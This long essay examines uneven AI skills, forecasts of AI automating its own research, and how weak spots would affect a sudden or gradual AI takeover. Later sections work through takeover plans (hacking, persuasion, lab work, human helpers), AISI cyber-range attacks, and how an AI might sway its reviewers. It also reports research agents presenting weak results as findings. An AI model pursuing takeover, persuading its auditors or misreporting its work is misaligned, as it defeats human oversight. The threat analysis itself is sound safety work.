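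Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 everyday tasks this year, and its successor fails 50 of them next year. In either year, a designer can build a test from ten tasks that the newest model fails, and that model will score close to zero on it. Someone who saw only the two scores would think nothing had changed, although the number of failed tasks had fallen by three-quarters.

The same selection can also make progress look too fast. Scores that start near zero can only go up, and developers have a reason to work on a test once it is famous. Scores could rise sharply on ten well-known weaknesses while hundreds of untested ones barely changed. A better measure would be a fixed, secret list of tasks drawn at random from what people do, but it would be hard to keep secret through years of testing.

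### Toner's reasons to expect lasting gaps

Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave her talk to an audience that mostly expected very powerful AI soon. She thought many of them treated jaggedness as temporary. She doesn't deny that AI may eventually surpass people at everything, but she argues that some abilities could arrive much later than others, and that the order matters. She compares this to mixing hot and cold fluids, where we know the temperature will even out but there can be a lot of turbulence first.

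One of her reasons is that some work is hard to verify. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even a plan for a child's summer is hard to score because there are different camps, dates and friends to consider. Results from late 2026 partly support this. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 beat Claude Opus 5.5 on many tests with objective answers but trailed it on two where a judge rates the finished work. But he calls Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, large and important.

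Another reason is that some of the information a job requires isn't written down. Toner has a colleague who manages grants through several awkward university systems. Some of the guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. The settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't solve this, because they only preserve what a model has already seen. Toner adds that after learning Georgetown's system, a model would probably have to start again at another university.

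Hostile settings are a further problem, because an AI's average score on a test in which no one is trying to make it fail is weak evidence of how it will perform against an opponent looking for the worst case. Scientists using AI in their own laboratory don't have anyone trying to sabotage it. But a company whose AI reads web pages has to worry about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the text that the AI reads, and an army's opponents have strong reasons to look for weaknesses in its AI.

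Toner also distinguishes physical work from purely mental work. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts, finds that they don't quite work, and builds different ones. A senior colleague could advise him by video, which would count as work that can be done remotely, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

Physical skills may now be improving faster than she expected. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots, including on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If Anthropic is right about the training, the model's skills transferred to a domain where models had been weak. But controlling a simulated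 robot is still much easier than working with a chemist's improvised equipment.

The main opposing view is that these gaps will last only until AI can do AI research, because it can then work out how to fix its own weaknesses. Toner illustrates the attitude behind this view with a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student and extends the line to an automated AI researcher. She says this view may be right. Automated research would probably solve clock reading quickly, since an AI researcher can generate as many clock images as it needs. To improve at grant management, it would first need access to the university and would then have to wait to learn which applications succeeded.

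### Faults that are harder to name

Mollick argues that Claude Fable 5.2 has changed what jaggedness looks like. In his review for One Useful Thing, he calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. When he asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, it worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games, all on the first attempt.

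For a task further from programming, Mollick had the model recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each fault in minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

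Anthropic found something similar in Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. The company's report, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biological research. For example, the model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

Mollick's account is one person's experience with tasks he chose, and the results on longer work are weaker. He asked Fable to start a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month, and its plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. But he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business. In the simulated year of Vending-Bench, Fable had fairly simple failings, overpaying and struggling with memory.

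In One Useful Thing, Mollick wonders, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase of jagged AGI will last. Faults of taste could outlast the trouble with clocks, because nobody can generate a million poems labeled with the right interpretation. Mollick also can't always tell whether the model is at fault. When Fable's first website bored him, he didn't know whether the model had poor taste, had different taste, or hadn't been told what he wanted.

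## Whether strength in AI research would spread to everything else

The view that Toner's gaps will last only until AI can do AI research relies on a loop with three steps:

1. A model that is very good at programming and running experiments speeds up AI research.
2. Faster research produces better methods, and with those a company builds a stronger model.
3. The stronger model is better at things the first one did badly. It also speeds up research further, so the loop starts again.

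The third step is Chalmers's condition that other abilities keep up with the one that amplifies itself. The loop could also stall before that step, if people still have to choose the research questions or if experiments have to wait for computing power. And some skills may need data that can only be collected in the outside world.

### Faster coding and faster research

In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into implementing experiments (programming, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (having ideas, deciding what to try first and working out what the results imply). They imagine a "superhuman coder" that implements experiments as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every researcher at the company. They guess that it would make coding about 100 times faster but AI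 progress only five times faster, because people would still spend time waiting for experiments to finish and discussing what to do next.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes this effect. If coding takes up a share f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project gets only 1.98 times faster. Further improvements in coding could not make the project more than twice as fast.

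Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Running more copies of an AI speeds up research less than proportionally. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by a group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, a hundred times as many coders work only about ten times as fast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as a company puts more agents and computing power on a problem, the agents will increasingly repeat one another's work, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which concludes that limits on parallel work could delay explosive progress even after AI has automated research.

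Computing power is another limit, since a million automated researchers can't test their ideas without chips. One reply is that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks shortages of chips and energy are unlikely to stall progress because it sees no sign of a slowdown so far.

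### Strong engineering, weak judgement

Choosing and interpreting experiments takes what AI researchers call *research taste*. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master this later than coding, partly because a computer can test a program much more easily than it can test whether an experiment was worth running.

The most direct evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, more credit for experiments, and internet access. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The original authors then marked the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

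The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers.

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, so a lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also left more than half of the model credit unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

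These problems persisted despite plenty of hints, so they probably weren't just lapses. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. So AI systems could recognise much of what was wrong when reviewing was their only job, but the agents couldn't use the criticism to improve their research.

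Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so the result fits a view they already held. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, reproduced nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

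Agents do much better at research when they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at optimising the training of a small language model, and at using a weaker model to help train a stronger one. Agents' skills therefore seem uneven within AI research too. They are strong at the parts a computer can score, and much weaker at deciding what would count as an answer or when to give up on an approach.

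Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weak evidence that AI can do good research. One of three manuscripts by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. But when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each of 20 poor papers had a 10% chance of acceptance, there would be an 88% chance that at least one got in.

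Anthropic has tried to measure AI models' judgement internally. It argues that only evidence from AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In one of its tests, which gentic.news summarises, a model and a human researcher each chose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

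That is quick progress, but the test involves choosing the next step in a session that already has a project, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide whether the project itself was any good. The test also comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much. But in an earlier METR experiment, cited by the AI Futures Project, people consistently overestimated how much AI was helping them. Even if the staff were right, research would progress less than four times as fast if much of the extra work had little value or had to wait for review.

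None of this shows that the loop is complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point was not inevitable. Meanwhile, people can supply the judgement that AI lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected elite scientists to do this at first by directing large teams of AI coders.

### Whether the loop would speed up or fade

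Writers disagree about what counts as self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out simple models of how AI might speed up AI research. Two of the nine economists who wrote it write for METR (2026) that very different definitions have caused a lot of confusion. A company whose engineers use Claude to write code already has some feedback from AI to AI research, but an explosion needs feedback strong enough that each round of improvement takes less time than the last.

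Davidson and Houlden (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, estimated how strong that feedback would be if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. They use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last because the easy discoveries are running out. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 60% chance of acceleration. They also estimated that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

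The AI Futures Project converts r into b, the time each doubling takes as a fraction of the time the previous one took:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

An r of 1.2 gives a b of 0.89. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and so on. The next table shows how much the choice of b matters. The forecasts measure progress in different ways, so the comparison is rough.

| Forecast | b | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
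| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast | about 0.7 | 3.2 years |
| Davidson and Houlden's median | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| No acceleration | 1 | 10 years |
| AI Futures Model's median | 1.2 | 26 years |

The AI Futures Project reached its higher figure by looking at research taste. In its median case, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress harder by 0.315 doublings and improves AI's research taste by 0.248 doublings. Software efficiency must therefore double about four times for taste to double once (1 / 0.248 = 4.03), which makes further progress harder by 1.27 doublings (4.03 × 0.315). The doubled taste offsets one of those 1.27 doublings in difficulty. The remaining 0.27 makes the next doubling of taste take about 20% longer, since 2^0.27 is about 1.2.

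Small changes in either number could reverse this result, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the group's simulations. The real pace would also be faster than the pace in the table, because companies would keep buying chips.

The weakest part is probably the estimate of how quickly taste improves. The AI Futures Project based it on how fast AI had moved from the level of a poor human performer to that of an excellent one in various other skills, all of which could be measured. If taste is harder to train because it's harder to score, it will improve more slowly and the loop is more likely to fade.

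METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids this problem by treating research taste and programming as one skill. It therefore forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research, but not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### From the best researcher to the best at everything

Even a loop that speeds up might only make AI better at AI research. The AI Futures Project's milestones show what the project assumes about other skills.

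In the group's model, a *superhuman AI researcher* can replace all the human researchers at an AI company and has the research taste of the best of them. A later milestone, TED-AI ("Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI"), is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, the system would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It can lack some skills at the start if it can acquire them within those three months.

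To get from one milestone to the other, the AI Futures Project estimates AI's research ability and derives general ability from that, rather than estimating how quickly AI will improve at law, persuasion or management. It measures research ability in units of the gap between a typical researcher at an AI company and the best one. The model counts an AI as a TED-AI once its research ability is a certain number of these gaps above that of the superhuman AI researcher. The model uses that number to represent transfer from research to other skills, and a high value can help stretch the time from automated coding to superintelligence to more than six and a half years. The group calls the translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

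A rule like this would have worked for the hypothetical company A only while the company kept training its models to negotiate. Likewise, the AI Futures Model's date for broad competence depends on the assumption that such competence follows from research ability, so the date is not evidence for that assumption.

The 2025 forecast measured a similar gap in years. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need, without AI's help or more computing power, to get from an AI vastly better than the best human researchers to one vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task. Their median estimate was 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years.

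They then divided by how much AI would speed up the work, which they put at 250 times at the start of this stage and 2,000 times at the end:

| Years of human research needed | At 250 times the speed | At 2,000 times the speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | 3.5 days | 11 hours |
| 95 | 4.6 months | 17 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 years | 500 years |

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, an AI vastly better than any human at AI research takes months to reach superintelligence, meaning it is vastly better than people at everything else too. At the top of their range, this takes centuries. They acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. Merely matching top experts in other fields would take less time, but these figures show how little anyone knows about the third step of the loop.

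The forecasters, who expected a very fast takeoff, gave only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be about as good as the best AI researchers, either because skills transferred or because the two jobs turned out to need much the same abilities. They gave a 55% chance that developers would have to build new training environments for the missing skills, and a 30% chance that they would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. So they weren't relying on skills to transfer even from programming to AI research, which are much closer to each other than AI research is to diplomacy.

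They also suggested some clever environments. A model whose training data ended six months ago could try to predict which research since then has proved most promising, or it could predict an experiment's result before someone ran it. An automated researcher could then build thousands of such environments, for other skills as well as its own. This is closer to Chalmers's idea of a designer that creates abilities it lacks than to the transfer researchers have measured in training experiments.

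### Skills that need the outside world

Better AI research could improve weak skills even if strength in one skill doesn't transfer to others. If an automated researcher found a way for models to learn from a tenth as many examples, every skill that has some examples would become easier to train, including reading clocks and drafting contracts.

The saving in time may be smaller for skills with slow feedback. Suppose a university learns after six months whether a grant application has succeeded, and a model needs 20 successive rounds of applications to become good at writing them. That takes ten years. With the better method it needs only two rounds, but that still takes a year because the method can't speed up the grant committee's decisions. The model could learn faster by using results from many universities at once, if they allowed it.

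The AI Futures Model leaves out this kind of delay because it implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland moved his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because he thought a shortage of suitable data might slow AI down. Kokotajlo is more optimistic and suggests that a company could learn from all the deployed copies of its model, which might make up for how slowly each one learns. He also thinks AI could automate most AI research before it can learn continually or from few examples, as people do, and could then help invent ways to do so.

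But a company can learn from AI copies working in hospitals and law firms only if those institutions use them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that faster model development doesn't remove the obstacles to using AI in the real world, and that AI companies need their systems in wide use for commercial reasons anyway.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argue that most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning. Researchers also have to work independently, deal with images as well as text, and keep a long project coherent. In their view, by the time an AI could do all this well enough to replace a researcher, it could already do most other jobs. If they are right, there is no need to explain how skill at AI research would spread to everything else, because the AI would already have those broad skills.

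The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found fit this argument well. The agents lost track of their instructions, misjudged how much time they had and kept using approaches that weren't working. An agent with those faults would also be a poor lawyer or project manager, so fixing them might improve AI at research and many other jobs at once, as the deep reading predicts.

Barnett and Erdil point out that research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. This is a good reason to expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work. It is less relevant here because an AI company could still automate its own research before anyone else's jobs. The research would only need to be valuable to that company.

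*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* gives a reason to expect AI to become strong at AI research before other work. In its account, developers trained models on broad data from the internet from about 2019 to 2023, and the models improved at nearly everything. Developers have since gone back to choosing particular skills to train, and they have most to gain from skills that speed up their own research. The essay predicts a year or two in which public models are far worse at unrelated tasks than they could be, because the best engineers are working on something else. Automation would then reach teachers and novelists more suddenly than AI researchers, who would have watched it happen gradually.

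On this account, the lag outside research would come mostly from a lack of attention, and a company could end much of it by deciding to. Barnett and Erdil's argument implies no long lag, because a complete researcher needs the same general abilities as everyone else. An AI that reliably produced the kind of research Kirgis's agents failed to produce, but still could not hold down an ordinary office job, would be a sign that they were wrong.

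## How many skills a sudden or gradual takeover needs

An AI that did brilliant research but couldn't do an office job might still be able to seize control. That would depend largely on how many skills a takeover requires, and on whether a person or a tool could supply the ones the AI lacks.

### Five skills in a row

Imagine a plan that needs hacking, persuasion, planning, laboratory work and management. Each has a 90% chance of working, and the plan fails if any of them fails. As in Coey's five-step job, the chances multiply:

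0.9⁵ = 0.59

If the system is bad at laboratory work, with only a 10% chance of success there, the result is:

0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066

The plan now works 6.6% of the time instead of 59%, although the system is as good as before at the other four skills. These numbers and those in the next table are only illustrations. The table shows some ways of making up for the weak skill.

| What happens at the weak step | Chance that the step works | Chance that the plan works |
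| --- | --- | --- |
| The system does it alone | 10% | 6.6% |
| A skilled person does it instead, with a 90% chance of success | 90% | 59% |
| The system tries, and a tool with an 80% chance of success is the backup | 82% | 54% |
| The system makes up to ten attempts | 65% | 43% |
| A skilled person does it, but there is a 30% chance that they expose the plan | 63% | 41% |

Like human helpers, repeated attempts are better suited to a gradual takeover than to a sudden one, because the first failure in a secret attack may alert the defenders.

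Multiplying the chances assumes that the skills fail independently. They probably don't, because one fault, such as poor memory, could make several fail at once. If all five always failed together, the first plan would work 90% of the time. If no two ever failed together, it would work only 50% of the time, because each skill would fail in a different tenth of the attempts.

Whether failures are independent matters much less when one skill is very weak, because a plan that needs a skill with a 10% chance of success can't work more than 10% of the time. Repeated attempts may also help less than the table suggests, since a system that completely lacks a skill will fail on the tenth attempt for the same reason as on the first.

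### Attacks on computer networks

Bostrom's list of superpowers includes hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and researchers have now tested AI on some version of each.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models' hacking skills on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

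The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three.

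In a chain this long, a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished three attempts in ten would get each step right 96.3% of the time. To finish six in ten, it would need 98.4%. But with the same reliability per step, the better model would finish an attack ten times as long only about 0.6% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes.

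The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it access to the network at the start. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had got into outside organisations' systems during tests, so these skills also work outside simulations. A sudden takeover would require beating defenders who knew something was wrong.

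A sudden takeover would also require one project to be well ahead of the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts that same spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics emphasised how closely GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests. Defenders can also use such models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

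### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that compared AI with people. In the first three, online volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, before and after a text chat, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them. The volunteers weren't told which they were talking to.

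| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| The same practised debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. But they took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. Once the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, its lead disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

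In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These results are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, although they could object, as with the £20 experiment, that participants had almost nothing to lose. The new experiments show that AI can persuade people better than experts can when little is at stake, but not that it could persuade an engineer to ignore an alarm, who would have much more reason to be suspicious and could ask colleagues.

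Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 might be due to chance. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

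How long persuasion lasts matters less for a sudden takeover, which might only require persuading someone for one evening. A gradual shift in public opinion would have to last, though an AI that people consulted every day could repeat its arguments. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Persuasive systems must also reach the people they are meant to persuade, few of whom will be paid to read the replies.

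### Borrowing someone's hands

A laboratory trial gives some idea of how much an AI could achieve through human helpers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other half to use the internet without AI.

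Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group got further through most of the procedures, and 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, so their experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

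One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That knowledge helped the novices less than one might expect. The models often gave them wrong information, which they could not easily recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Novices do much better when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even some experts. There is also evidence that AI is useful in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for an experiment, and that novices succeeded at difficult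 laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies.

In the five-skill plan, replacing the AI with a skilled person restored the weak step to 90%. The trial suggests that it might stay much lower if an untrained person followed an AI's instructions. An AI could try to hire professionals, but they would be more likely to realise what they were making. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

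The hacking, persuasion and laboratory tests each measured one kind of work. A takeover would also require combining these kinds of work and handling surprises over weeks or months. The evidence that AI agents can do this is weaker. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept using approaches that weren't working, and Claude Fable 5.2 mismanaged a simulated vending business. An agent with those faults could ruin a takeover plan even if it excelled at each individual skill.

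### How much work people have handed over

In a gradual takeover, AI would take over thousands of jobs, and its failure at one wouldn't undo its success at the rest. How much institutions still depend on people therefore matters more than whether AI fails at any particular job.

Between 17% and 20% of U.S. businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, puts the figure at 22% by the end of July. Earlier figures are lower partly because the survey, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), asked only about AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025. It now asks about AI used in any business function.

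Using AI is very different from depending on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of the businesses using AI used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, and only 2% of businesses had reduced employment because of AI.

Other surveys find much higher adoption but equally small effects on jobs. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over three years and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI. Only 18% of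 those users had fully integrated it into their main operations, and 84% reported no change in their workforce.

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on which firms a survey covers and what it counts as use. The small effect on employment is more consistent, and it matters more for the argument about gradual takeover. Companies and governments that need people's work almost as much as before still have the reasons to serve people that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts they will lose.

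The surveys don't show that gaps in AI's skills are the main obstacle to adoption. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most businesses that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to what they do. Some may be right, though others may not have checked. In an August 2026 survey by the New York Fed, more than a third of non-adopters worried about privacy or security, about as many worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff who could use AI well. Of these problems, only accuracy clearly concerns what AI can do. A company could overcome the other two without better models.

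There is also some sign of the competitive pressure that the slow argument predicts. In the Census paper, businesses that used AI more widely performed better commercially, and those that used it in more functions were more likely to have cut jobs because of it. But successful businesses may simply have more money to spend on AI.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for the effect of one very strong skill surrounded by weaker ones. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who used every kind of tool recorded 180% more changes to code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four large app stores, total use of newly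 launched apps didn't increase.

People still had to review the code, combine it with the rest of the software and prepare it for release. Demirer and his co-authors used an *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily AI's output could replace this human effort. A value of zero would mean that neither can replace the other, and larger values mean that replacement is easier. They estimated 0.25, which is low.

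A simple version of their model shows what this implies. Let A be the work that AI produces and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited A would raise it by only 26%. If A and H both double, output doubles.

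This supports the view that gaps in AI's skills keep people necessary. But the estimate is for software, and Demirer and his co-authors couldn't observe most of the software that companies write for their own use. They also expect the constraint to loosen if AI takes over later stages or learns to write code that needs less review.

Some of the limits on AI agents come from what people permit them to do. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the most independent coding agents in the study can't release software directly, by design, so people do that step. A company in a hurry could decide to let the agents do it.

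### Do the people in between stay in control?

People who cover AI's weak spots have power because a reviewer whose approval is required for every change can refuse a bad one, and a company that can't release anything without reviewers has to listen to them.

But reviewing takes time. In the GitHub study, AI tools raised the number of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) to 2.5 times its previous level. If reviewers worked the same hours as before, they could spend only 40% as much time on each request. They could rely more on the AI's own explanation of its work, but that would expose them to persuasion, one of its strongest skills. Participants in the persuasion experiments were mostly unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goals could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it.

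A company can check whether its reviewers are in control by looking at how often they overrule the AI and what happens when they do. If they reject one change in ten and the company waits for a better version, they have some control. If they have rejected nothing for a year, the AI may be very good or they may have stopped checking. The company could find out which by occasionally slipping in a change with a known fault.

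Even real control may not last. When a reviewer corrects an AI's mistake, a developer could use the correction to train the next model, so reviewers can help close the skill gap that makes them necessary. In the years before it closes, governments can still pass laws, and institutions can decide which powers should stay with people.

How much influence people keep also depends on which jobs are left to them, since a government can do without software reviewers more easily than without soldiers.

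### Which weak spots would block each route

| Weak spot | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting past alert defenders | Blocks plans that depend on seizing other people's computers | Doesn't block it, because institutions give AI access themselves |
| Persuading people to act against their interests | Blocks plans that need willing accomplices, unless payment or deception is enough | Doesn't block it, because managers have their own reasons to adopt AI |
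| Skilled manual work | Blocks plans that need new physical technology, unless skilled people help | Slows it, and could block it if armies and other vital services still needed people |
| Keeping a long plan on course | Blocks most plans, since asking for help risks exposure | Doesn't block it while people correct mistakes, but gives them some influence |
| Learning an organisation's unwritten rules | Blocks few plans, because an attacker needn't run the organisation normally | Slows it in each organisation separately |
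| Reading clocks | Blocks almost nothing, because a tool can do it | Blocks almost nothing, for the same reason |

A weak spot can block a sudden takeover if it affects even one step that the system can't avoid, repeat or safely delegate. The best current candidate for such a weak spot is keeping a long plan on course while people try to stop it. AISI's longest simulated attack represented 20 hours of human work on an undefended network, though companies have released stronger models since.

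A weakness could block a gradual takeover only if all the available AI systems shared it and it affected work that institutions can't do without. Manual work is a plausible example, but robots are improving. Accountability could also be a barrier if the law requires a person to make certain decisions. A legislature could remove that barrier, but better models wouldn't, because it doesn't depend on what AI is bad at.
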